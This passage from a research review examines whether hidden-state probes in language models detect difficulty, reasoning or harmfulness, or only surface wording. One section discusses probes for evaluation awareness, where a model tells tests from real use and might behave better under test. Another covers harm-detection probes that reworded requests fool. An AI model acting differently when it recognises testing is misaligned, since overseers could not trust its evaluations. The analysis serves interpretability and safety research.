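The two probabilities multiply, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the model answers correctly only 9% of the time. The researchers interpret the first dimension as reasoning about the immediate effects of actions, and the second as searching through the situations that could arise.

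They then trained ridge regression on hidden states from Qwen3.5 9B and 27B to predict d₁ and d₂. Each probe was trained on seven tasks and tested on the eighth. The table shows the squared error, averaged over the two dimensions.

| Predictor | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Task identity | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Four surface features | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Hidden states with those features removed | 3.37 | 3.60 |
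| Hidden states, shuffled labels | 3.99 | 4.24 |

Task identity doesn't help with a task that was absent from training, so its error of 4.00 is essentially that of guessing the average. Hidden states reduce this error by 18% in the smaller model and 32% in the larger one. The surface features reduce it by only 5%: the number of actions, the number of predicates (the types of fact that describe a situation), an estimate of how many choices each step offers, and the length of the plan.

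Removing these features from the hidden states by residualisation reduces the 9B probe's advantage over the surface baseline only from 0.52 to 0.44, but it cuts the 27B probe's advantage by about four fifths, from 1.09 to 0.21.

The researchers take the 27B probe's lower error as a sign that larger models encode planning difficulty more explicitly. After residualisation, however, the 27B probe does worse than the smaller model's, so the apparent benefit of scale disappears. The 27B probe still beats guessing by 0.40, so some information remains.

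Removing the features raises the 27B probe's error by 0.88, which is odd because the features alone improve on guessing by only 0.19. Residualisation may also remove useful information that correlates with the features, and the errors may be unstable because there are so few tasks.

The probe mostly has to predict the average difficulty of the held-out task. Differences between tasks account for about 80% of the error from guessing, so the test has only eight data points for the largest part of the label. On the second dimension, the task averages range from −3.17 to +3.63, and the easiest and hardest tasks alone account for about 80% of the differences between tasks. The researchers also chose the layer with the lowest error on the held-out tasks, which gives the hidden states an advantage over the baselines. Choosing the layer using only the seven training tasks would avoid this.

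Holding out a task doesn't remove all cues in the wording, either. Each prompt includes an instruction about the answer's format, and this instruction allows the answer "None" in only three tasks, the same three that the researchers classify as depending mainly on the second dimension. A rule that checked only whether the instruction contains "None", then predicted the average difficulty of the training tasks that match on this, would have an error of about 3.1, based on the published task averages. That is lower than the 9B probe's 3.29 but higher than the 27B probe's 2.72.

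The probes may not be using the word "None", but the control can't rule it out, because its four surface features describe the planning problem and not the wording of the prompt. A text-only classifier with the same held-out tasks would be a better baseline. It would also help to report how well the probe ranks the 130 questions within a held-out task, since they all have the same format instruction.

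### Whether transferred probes rank the same questions alike

A probe that transfers well to a new dataset may still detect a different property from a probe trained on that dataset. Yao, Anand and colleagues tested this in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), using probes that separate rhetorical questions ("Who would ever agree with this?") from requests for information. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, with hidden states from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

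Probes trained on one dataset had an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, only modestly lower than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. But when Yao and colleagues applied both probes to the same questions, the Spearman correlation between the two probes' rankings was often 0.5 or lower in the deeper layers.

They also measured the overlap between the 20% of questions that each probe ranked as most rhetorical, dividing the number of questions in both lists by the number in either. The overlap was often below 0.2, meaning the lists shared less than a third of their questions. Two random lists of that size would have an overlap of about 0.11.

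The top-ranked examples suggest why the two probes' rankings differ. On the Reddit data, the Reddit probe gave its highest scores to passages that use rhetorical questions to organise a long argument, while the Twitter probe gave its highest scores to short questions whose rhetorical effect is local. The Twitter probe's second-ranked example was a genuine request for information about a dispute over visiting rights.

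Some of what transfers between the datasets could also be a tendency to score long passages higher. The top 1% of passages averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit probe and 126 for the Twitter probe, compared with 58.5 for the Reddit dataset as a whole.

Yao and colleagues conclude that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions that emphasise different cues. However, the low agreement between probes is partly due to their limited accuracy. If two probes had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 and made independent errors, their rankings would correlate at only about 0.25. A correlation of 0.5 therefore suggests that they share more than the ability to predict the label. Probes trained with different methods also disagreed within a single dataset, where the overlap between their top-ranked questions was only about 0.25.

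The same comparison would be useful for difficulty. The 21-language study correlates each probe's predictions with the labels, not with the predictions of other probes. Two probes that correlate with the labels at 0.82 and 0.78 could have a correlation with each other as low as 0.29. Applying an English-trained probe and a Korean-trained probe to the same Korean problems would show whether they agree on which ones are hard.

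### Mathematics, code and general knowledge

Most probes tested across datasets predict a model's own success, not human-rated difficulty. They often work on new datasets within the same subject. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a probe that helps decide when a model should abandon a problem. The probe transferred well in both directions between GSM8K's grade-school problems and the much harder OlympiadBench. The paper suggests that it detects general signs of eventual correctness, not surface cues specific to one dataset. But the probe can use hidden states from the middle of the reasoning, when the model may already be struggling, so its success is weaker evidence of what can be predicted from the question alone.

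*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that probes for code correctness stayed well above chance when moved between the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench.

Results for transfer between sets of general questions are mixed. Zhu and colleagues' difficulty probe, trained on ScienceQA, reached an AUROC of 0.89 on MMBench, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 for probes trained on MMBench itself. A probe trained on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, scored only 0.66 on CommonsenseQA, where probes trained on that dataset scored 0.81 to 0.83. Without a text-only classifier trained and tested on the same pairs of datasets for comparison, it's hard to say how much of the successful transfer depends on shared question types.

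Transfer can also depend on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe on Llama beat a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and by 15.2 points on new datasets. The corresponding probes on Gemma and Qwen did worse than this baseline, on average, on new datasets.

Probes transfer much less reliably between subjects, as when those trained on trivia failed on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of their datasets, and the directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly perpendicular to each other. The researchers suggest that some of these probes had learned dataset-specific cues.

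*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) tested Gemma-3 on medical questions and on questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. Probes trained on one task and tested on the other scored close to chance on average. Reducing the hidden state from 2,560 numbers to 250 raised the AUROC on held-out data by 0.06 to 0.69 for the medical questions, and by 0.04 to 0.81 for the passage questions. The full-sized probes had probably overfitted their training data.

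*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with classifiers that use a model's hidden states to tell correct answers from mistakes. Classifiers for different tasks had little in common. When the researchers limited each one to a few of the numbers in the hidden state, the numbers used were almost entirely different from task to task. Combining several probes or tasks didn't solve the problem.

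Mehrafarin and Konstas report a more positive result. They trained a separate probe on each of 25 tasks to predict whether a state copied from a model's reasoning will lead to a correct direct answer, then tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. In both models, 587 of the 600 transfers were above chance. AUROC for transfer between different types of reasoning averaged 0.65 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, but transfer to or from arithmetic was weaker, at about 0.55 to 0.63.

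Position in the reasoning could explain the weakest arithmetic transfers, which score about the same as the position-only control probes did on their own tasks. The overall averages are well above that level.

Probes trained on trivia transfer poorly to mathematics, perhaps partly because success depends on different things. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, whereas success on factual questions depends partly on what the particular model knows. A probe trained on trivia can learn to detect familiar people and places, but that doesn't help with a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. The probe's failure on GSM8K therefore doesn't show that the model has no representation of mathematical difficulty.

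Human-rated difficulty would allow a cleaner test of transfer between mathematics and code. Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on human-rated difficulty for AMC and Codeforces problems, but they tested each probe only on its own dataset. Lugoloobi and colleagues say they didn't test transfer from mathematics to code. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* tests transfer of its DeepMath probe only to GSM8K, which is also mathematics.

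A researcher could train a probe on AMC problems and test how well it ranks Codeforces problems by difficulty, then do the same with a TF-IDF classifier and a sentence-embedding model as baselines. Clues that identify the AIME or a calculus round would not help on Codeforces, so if the probe clearly outperformed both baselines, that would be stronger evidence of a general difficulty estimate than transfer between translations of the same problems. A low score would be less informative, because what makes a problem hard to program may differ from what makes it hard to solve on paper.

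## Datasets built to break the link between label and wording

A transfer test works only if the new questions happen to lack the surface cues found in the old ones. Researchers can instead build a dataset in which label and wording vary separately, either by matching questions on a surface feature or by pairing every value of that feature with every label. They have mostly done this for labels other than difficulty, such as whether a question calls for reasoning or recall, whether a prompt comes from a test, and whether a request is harmful. Probes for all three labels score close to 100% on ordinary datasets, but much of that accuracy depends on format, phrasing or the source of the text.

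### One direction for reasoning and recall

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim that models represent the difference between reasoning questions and memory questions along one direction in their hidden states. "What is (5 + 2) × 3?" is a reasoning question, and "What is the capital of the USA?" is a memory question. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. At each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state of the memory questions from that of the reasoning questions, then scored each question by its position along the resulting direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a similar method for correct and incorrect answers.

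The reasoning group contained GSM8K, its multilingual version MGSM, and the MMLU-Pro questions that GPT-4o rated above 0.5 on a scale from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning). MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The memory group contained the other MMLU-Pro questions, short factual questions from PopQA, and humanities questions from a Chinese exam.

The two groups separated clearly in the middle layers. Hong and colleagues argue that superficial wording can't explain this, because the same direction separates the groups across formats, subjects and languages. This is evidence that the direction doesn't depend on English vocabulary or multiple-choice layout. But it could still depend on other surface features, since word problems in any language contain numbers and ask for a quantity, and most humanities questions don't.

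Their best evidence comes from within MMLU-Pro, where recognising the dataset doesn't help. The scores had a Spearman correlation with GPT-4o's ratings of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Subject could still explain much of this correlation, since GPT-4o presumably rates most mathematics questions as reasoning and many history questions as recall. Correlations within each subject would help show whether it does. GPT-4o's ratings also determined which MMLU-Pro questions went into each average, so the correlations may be slightly too high.

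In two of the published mismatches, GPT-4o rated the question as recall, but Llama's hidden states fell on the reasoning side. One question asks how fast a 4G network transmits data. The other gives the speed of a sound wave in air and asks for the speed of a wave with four times the frequency. This looks like a calculation, but it only requires knowing that the speed stays the same. A direction that responded to the topic or phrasing of physics problems would produce both errors.

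Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for the sound question, that the model was overthinking. It did reason about wavelengths, and wrongly answered that the speed falls to a quarter. If so, the direction would reflect the reasoning the model was about to do, even though the question didn't call for it. These examples come from 184 mismatched questions that Llama also answered wrongly, so they don't show how common either kind of error is.

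### What length matching left in place

Nabi (2026, *Beyond Fixed Directions*) tested the same distinction in a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and paid more attention to surface features. Nabi first compared competition problems from MATH-500 with PopQA questions. Length alone distinguished the two sets with 96.5% accuracy because the mathematics problems were much longer.

Pairing each problem with a factual question of almost the same length left only 20 examples. Nabi therefore added GSM8K to the reasoning group and TriviaQA to the recall group, sorted the questions by length into bins 10 tokens wide, and drew 200 from each group so that the two samples had similar length distributions. The table shows cross-validated results on these 400 questions.

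| Classifier | Accuracy | Errors out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 64.75% | 141 |
| TF-IDF | 96.00% | 16 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 99.75% | 1 |
| Linear probe, shuffled labels | 48.75% | 205 |

Matching made length a much weaker predictor of group, but it still did better than chance. If every bin held equal numbers from both groups, knowing the bin would give only 50% accuracy, so the remaining advantage must come from length differences within bins or from bins that weren't perfectly balanced.

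Word counts still gave 96% after length matching because every reasoning question came from a mathematics dataset and every recall question from a trivia dataset. The 200 questions of each type chosen for similar length still differed in subject, so a classifier that recognises the subject can label nearly all of them correctly. Shuffling the labels doesn't test for this, since it also breaks the link between label and subject.

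The probe made 15 fewer errors than TF-IDF, but it could easily have done so by recognising related words and topics. Even at the first layer, the difference between the group averages had an AUROC of about 0.992, almost the same as TF-IDF's 0.991. Nabi acknowledges the confound and describes the direction as separating the two groups of tasks, not as a general axis of reasoning.

To remove the confound, a dataset would need recall questions about mathematics, such as "Who proved Fermat's Last Theorem?", and reasoning questions without mathematics, such as "Anna is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Carl. Who is the oldest?"

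Nabi also found that projecting onto a single direction worked as well as the full probe with 1,024 weights, and takes this as evidence against a mixture of cues such as length, topic and task format. But a single direction can still mix cues, because a difference between averages combines every way in which the groups differ. Suppose a model represents numbers, mathematical topic and the need for reasoning along three perpendicular directions, and the groups' averages differ by 1 along each. The difference is (1, 1, 1), a single direction. If the model didn't represent the need for reasoning, the difference would be (1, 1, 0), which is also a single direction and could separate the groups just as well. The same objection applies to the direction found by Hong and colleagues.

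When groups are this different, many directions can separate them. In one middle layer, the direction given by the difference between the groups' averages and the direction given by the probe's weights had a cosine similarity of only about 0.73 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular), yet both separated the groups almost perfectly. Nabi repeated the analysis on a version of Qwen trained further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The directions from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, but each version's own direction still separated the groups almost perfectly. A text-only classifier would also score the same before and after training, so the stable score isn't evidence that the directions represent reasoning rather than wording.

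### Test questions and user messages

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety testing because a model that recognises tests might behave better during them. Some of the evidence for it comes from probes that distinguish benchmark questions from users' messages to chatbots. But benchmark questions often have a fixed format, such as four lettered options, and users' messages rarely do.

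In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated context from format by using prompts with all four combinations of the two. The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, adjusted for length, and a second probe was trained on all four combinations. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as "evaluation", using hidden states from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

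| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Evaluation | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages from ShareGPT | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as test questions | Ordinary use | Test | 94.5% | 7.2% |

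The standard probe follows format almost perfectly at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. The probe seems to respond to the template rather than to formal style. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages in academic language without a test format, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

It's less clear that the standard probe is wrong. A user's request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like part of a test, and a person might well label it "evaluation" too. The opening line of a conversation may contain no sign that it comes from a test. The labels in these two groups are based on where the text came from, which a reader often couldn't tell.

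This makes the second probe's success hard to interpret. Its test prompts were a random 20% of the pooled data, so its training data included examples from all four groups. It could have learned to recognise the style of MuTual's dialogues, which were also shorter than the other prompts, and of DeepSeek-V3's rewrites. Its perfect score on the MuTual lines suggests something like this, since a single line of dialogue gives so little information about context. Devbunova treats MuTual as an approximation, but concludes that the probe learned context once format no longer predicted the label. Testing the probe on conversational evaluations from a source not used in training would show whether it did.

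Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran Devbunova's prompts through 32 open models and measured how well the models' own judgements separated evaluation from ordinary use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on a set of chat transcripts, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.491, down from 0.644. Both correctly classified more than 90% of benchmark questions but almost no user messages in test format. Either the models rely on format too, or the intended context isn't visible in many of these prompts.

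On another dataset, probes did much better than the models' answers. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on questions that resembled either a test or deployment, then tested them on reworded versions of held-out questions. The probes' AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where rewording cut the accuracy of Gemma's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. The researchers conclude that the representation doesn't depend on format. The probes do tolerate rewording, but rewording preserves a question's subject, so it is a weaker test than changing context and format independently.

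### Harmless requests in the wording of harmful ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, changed the content of requests and kept the sentence structure. They began with probes that separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions with over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the label from the frequencies of words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%, which left little room for a probe's accuracy to show that it read more than wording.

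Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Next, GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests so that they no longer followed the original sentence patterns.

AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and the ordinary instructions came from Alpaca. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original AdvBench test to 20.6% on requests edited to remove the harm. The correct answer for the edited requests is "benign", so the probe still classified 79.4% of them as malicious. The table converts the other results in the same way.

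| Model | Source of requests | Accuracy on original test | Harmless edits classified as malicious | Same edits after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
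| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Rewording changed the probes' answers far more than removing the harm did. For Llama on AdvBench, rewording cut the share classified as malicious by 75 percentage points. Individual words also affected the probes' answers. XSTest includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions.

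The test may exaggerate the effect of sentence structure. HarmBench has 200 requests, so a held-out fifth would contain 40. An accuracy such as 24.5% is possible with 200 requests (49 correct) but not with 40. The edited set therefore probably included versions of requests from the probe's training data. The probe had learned to classify the original requests as malicious, and the edits changed only a few words.

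Harmful requests that have been reworded but are still harmful, a fourth combination, are also missing. A probe that labelled everything "benign" unless it resembled AdvBench would do well on the reworded harmless requests without detecting harm. Tests on other datasets suggest that this is a real concern. A Llama probe trained on harmful requests from BeaverTails detected only 41.7% of those in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. However, these figures depend on the probe's classification threshold, and AUROC would show whether it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

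Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers infer that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but the models judged only the original requests, which a classifier using word counts can also label well. The models' answers on the edited requests would have been a better comparison.

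### How far these results apply to difficulty

Scores on held-out questions, which Lugoloobi and Russell used to judge their difficulty probes, did not reveal these problems. But the results don't imply that difficulty probes would fail as badly. In the studies by Nabi, Devbunova, and Wang and colleagues, the source of a prompt determined its label in the standard training data. Contest problems vary in difficulty within each contest, so recognising the source is not enough to predict difficulty. Word counts are also a weaker baseline on AMC problems, and the probes clearly outperform them there.

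A failed probe also does not show that the model lacks the property. Devbunova's two probes used the same model and the same kind of classifier, but the standard probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation, while the other classified 7.2% that way. The hidden states contained information that could separate those messages from real benchmark questions, but the standard probe's training did not require it to use that information.

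In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) give an example closer to difficulty. They wrote pairs of prompts that contain the same problem but present it more clearly in one prompt than in the other. In one version, they shuffled the statements of several problems together. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 89.5% to 55.1% across five models. Prompt length didn't distinguish ordered from shuffled prompts (AUROC 0.50), but a probe on the final question token separated them perfectly.

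Whether shuffling is a confound depends on the label. It is not one when the label is model success, because shuffling is a real cause of failure. When the label is the difficulty of the underlying problem, shuffling changes only the presentation, and a probe could score well by detecting unclear presentation if the harder problems in a dataset were also presented less clearly.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a small neural network to score how demanding the presentation is, using 30 summary statistics of the activations. Both presentations in each training pair used the same problem, so difficulty could not distinguish them. They then applied the score to easy and difficult problems in the same prompt structure. From easy to difficult problems, the models' accuracy fell by 16.9 percentage points in mathematics and 56.6 points in analogies, but the score changed by only +6.1% and −6.2%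 of the usual gap between clear and unclear presentations. These are averages over five models, so larger changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Still, training on matched pairs seems to have produced a score that depends little on difficulty. Training a difficulty probe this way would require pairs that look alike but differ in difficulty.

### Near-identical problems of unequal difficulty

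*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) already provides suitable pairs of problems. It contains two versions of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, each made with a small edit. The simple edit changes the answer but not the method. The hard edit makes the original method fail, so the problem needs a more difficult one. Twelve doctoral students wrote the edits, and another annotator checked each answer.

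| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59% | 52% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 32% | 10% |

The hard versions are clearly harder for these 2024 models, but they remain very close to the originals. Huang and colleagues used text embeddings to search all 279 originals for the source of each edited problem, and the correct one nearly always ranked first, for both hard and simple edits.

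No published study appears to have tested whether a difficulty probe gives higher scores to the hard versions of problems in MATH-Perturb. Ishraq and colleagues used the dataset as an external check when predicting whether a model's answers survive changes to a problem, but they don't report their difficulty scores for the simple and hard versions.

One of the original problems asks for all integers n that satisfy

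⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. If n is even, the left side is 0. If n is odd, it can be written as 2m + 1, and the left side simplifies to m. So m is 2, and the only solution is n = 5. Changing the 2 on the right to 3 would be a simple edit, because the same steps give n = 7.

The hard version asks for the smallest integer that satisfies

⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2

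There are three cases, depending on the remainder when n is divided by 3. If the remainder is 1, then n = 3m + 1 and the left side is ⌊2m/3 + 1/9⌋. This equals 2 when m is 3 or 4, so n is 10 or 13. The other remainders give no solutions, and the answer is 10.

As in the example about the last digits of powers of 3, only a probe of difficulty should reliably score the hard version above the other two. A probe of surface features or topic should give all three similar scores, except where an edit happens to add or remove a cue.

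A researcher could train a probe on AMC problems and count how often it scores the hard version of a problem above the simple one. With 279 pairs, a probe scoring at random would usually do this for 44% to 56% of them. The training set would have to exclude the original problems, because many MATH problems come from the AMC and AIME. If the probe predicts a model's success, the comparison should use that model's success rate on each version.

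Even these pairs need text-only baselines. The hard version above is about the "smallest" value and the original about "all" values, and a classifier might have learned that problems about the smallest value tend to be hard. In another pair, about people seated at a round table, the hard edit lengthens the problem from 33 words to 53. If TF-IDF or length also ranked most of the hard versions higher, the probe's success would be weaker evidence that it reads difficulty rather than wording.

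A probe trained on ordinary problems might fail this test even if the model represents the difference. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) compares standard probes with minimal pairs, which are questions that differ in one small respect, as ways to find intermediate values in a model's calculations. In one Qwen model, the best probe trained on up to 5,249 distinct questions scored 0.19, while minimal pairs scored 0.91. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on up to 45,249 questions raised the probe's score to 0.52, well below the 0.86 from minimal pairs. Comparing near-identical questions removes most of the variation unrelated to the property. Researchers could therefore also train a difficulty probe on the change in hidden state between the simple and hard versions of some problems, then test it on others.

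Training that way would need more than 279 pairs, and arithmetic puzzles could supply them. *4OPS* (2026) uses an exact solver to find the fewest operations that produce a target from a set of numbers. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 50, for example, a target of 58 takes one operation, 50 + 8, while 59 takes three, 50 + 3 × (8 − 5). The two puzzles differ by a single digit. The solver's measure of difficulty may not match how hard people find the puzzles, and *4OPS* leaves that comparison to future work. The puzzles would therefore need some human ratings before they could be used to test a probe of human difficulty.

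## Whether models use the direction a probe finds

Even a probe that passed every test for reliance on surface wording would show only that a model's hidden states contain information about difficulty. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the hidden states as it runs and examine its output. The results conflict. Sheng et al. changed the length of models' reasoning severalfold by pushing hidden states along a difficulty direction, but Ishraq et al. and Gjølbye et al. tried related interventions and found no effect on length.

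### Steering, ablation and the probe's own output

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state, and ablation removes whatever the hidden state contains along v:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here v has length 1 and α sets the strength. If a hidden state has a component of 3 along v, steering with α = 2 raises that component to 5, and ablation sets it to 0.

Steering along a probe's weights always changes the probe's output at that layer, because

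w·(h + αv) + b = ŷ + α(w·v)

When a unit steering vector v points along a linear probe's weight vector w, adding αv to the activations changes the probe's prediction by α times the length of w. This follows from arithmetic and holds even for a probe trained on random labels. The predictions of probes at later layers will usually change too. These changes therefore don't show that the model uses the direction, which is a weakness of Raimondi and Gabbrielli's steering along Bloom levels.

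*Decodability is Not Causality* shows that removing features from a model's hidden state can change a probe's output a lot while changing few of the model's answers. It studies Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it labels statements true or false, and uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into thousands of simpler features. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe flipped only 6%, though it changed the probe's output almost five times as much as removing the shared features did. Removing 16 random features flipped 1%.

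A change in behaviour is better evidence that a model uses a direction, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) shortens responses by 8.4% to 20.0% by steering along a confidence direction. If steering towards "easy" also shortens answers, the direction could represent difficulty, confidence or just a readiness to stop. Longer answers also need checking, because the extra text may not be further reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), gentle steering lengthens the reasoning, but strong steering mostly adds repetitive loops.

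Researchers can test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect by adding a random vector as long as the steering vector. In *VERS* (2026), which steers models towards shorter reasoning, random vectors added at the same places left the output close to normal. This control shows that the choice of direction matters, but not what the direction represents.

### An "easy" direction that stops repetition

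Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the weights of its AMC difficulty probe, at strengths from −3 (towards "easy") to +3 (towards "hard"), and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on questions that the probe rated easy, medium and hard, with the clearest gains at −3. It also shortened the answers and made the model write more Python code. Steering towards "hard" lengthened the answers and generally lowered accuracy on medium and hard questions, although a strength of +1 helped on the hard ones.

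In their main example, the model must find how many positive numbers there are if they sum to 96, their squares sum to 144 and their cubes sum to 216. Since 144² = 96 × 216, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality forces all the numbers to be equal, so each is 144/96 = 1.5 and there are 64 of them. With steering at −3, the model mentions this inequality, suggests some code and answers 64. Without steering and at +3, it repeats the fragment "legitim" until it runs out of space.

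Stopping such loops could produce most of the reported effects even if the model's estimate of each problem's difficulty stayed the same. Suppose 100 of the 500 answers loop until they reach a limit of 3,000 tokens, and the other 400 take 600 tokens each. The average is 1,080 tokens. If steering prevents half of the loops, and those 50 answers also take 600 tokens each and half of them are right, the average falls to 840 tokens and accuracy rises by 5 percentage points.

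Lugoloobi and Russell credit the higher accuracy to less "hallucination", by which they seem to mean this kind of repetition. Steering along directions that have nothing to do with difficulty can have a similar effect, so the improvement doesn't establish that the model loops because it represents the problem as too hard. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) steers Llama-3.1-8B towards logical reasoning. Answers that had been wrong became almost ten steps shorter on average, apparently because the steering cut out unproductive loops, while answers that had been right became about two steps longer.

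Steering in opposite directions has opposite effects, which suggests that the direction matters, since a general disturbance would be more likely to help or harm both ways. Comparing only questions on which the steered and unsteered answers both finish would show whether steering still has an effect without the repetition. It would also help to steer along random directions, and to test whether an ordinary penalty on repeated text improves accuracy as much.

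Difficulty does not easily explain the increase in code. Perhaps the "easy" end of the AMC scale happens to lie near a style of answer in which the model writes code and rarely loops. Lugoloobi and Russell tested steering on only one model and caution that the effects may be specific to it.

### Probes tracked during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also made this model write more code, and Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that training and steering work through the same mechanism. They trained the model on 8,890 MATH problems of at least moderate difficulty and saved a copy after every step. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67.

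Copies with better AMC probes were also more accurate after adjustment for training progress, which meant subtracting a straight-line trend over training from both probe score and accuracy. The slope between the remainders was +6.66 for the AMC probes and −0.63 (p = 0.022) for the GSM8K probes, so better GSM8K probes went with lower accuracy. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that training may refine the representation of human difficulty in a way that helps the model reason.

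Subtracting a straight-line trend may not remove the effect of training progress, though. Accuracy reached no new highs after step 43, so it probably rose steeply and then flattened. Subtracting a straight line from such a curve leaves an arch. If the AMC probes' scores also rose quickly and then levelled off, they would leave an arch of the same shape and correlate with accuracy even if neither affected the other. If the GSM8K probes' scores fell quickly and then levelled off, they would leave an upside-down arch and correlate negatively with accuracy.

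Training also changes every weight in the model, so it can't isolate the effect of the difficulty direction. Ablating that direction in the trained model and measuring accuracy on MATH500 would be a more direct test.

### Attention heads that raise the difficulty rating

In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee and colleagues changed parts of the model instead of adding a vector. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own contribution to the hidden state. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they kept one head in the last layer at a time, set the others to zero, and measured how far the remaining contribution pointed along their difficulty probe:

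s_i = (z_i·w) / ‖w‖

Here z_i is the contribution of head i and w is the probe's weights. They compared each head's average s_i on DeepMath problems at levels 9 and 3, and picked four "hard" heads and four "easy" ones. To raise the difficulty rating, they doubled the hard heads' output and cut the easy heads' output to a tenth. To lower it, they did the reverse.

The probe's average rating moved in the intended direction. At level 3, it rose from 2.7 to 3.8 when the aim was to raise it and fell to 1.6 when the aim was to lower it. At level 9, it rose from 9.6 to 10.2 and fell to 7.1. Lee and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads specialise in perceiving difficulty. But they chose the heads for their effect on this same probe, so the rating would move even if the model made no use of it. For example, if an easy head lowers the rating by 0.5 and a hard head raises it by 0.4, cutting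 the easy one to a tenth adds 0.45 to the rating and doubling the hard one adds 0.4.

Answer length in tokens is a better test, and it fell by 3% to 15% on problems at levels 3 to 5 when the rating rose. Lee and colleagues explain that models like this one tend to cut their attempts short on problems that seem hard. They add that some models also write much less on the hardest problems without any intervention.

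The paper's figures allow a rough test of this explanation. Raising the heads' rating of a level 3 problem to 3.8 brings it close to 3.9, the normal rating of a level 4.5 problem. If the rating controlled effort, the model should write about as much as it normally does on problems with that rating. The fourth column below gives an estimate of that amount, interpolated between levels.

| Level | Rating before and after | Tokens before | Tokens expected at the new rating | Tokens after |
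|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.7 → 3.8 | 809 | about 1,030 | 692 |
| 3.5 | 2.9 → 4.1 | 971 | about 1,020 | 848 |
| 4.0 | 3.5 → 4.8 | 1,108 | about 1,050 | 938 |

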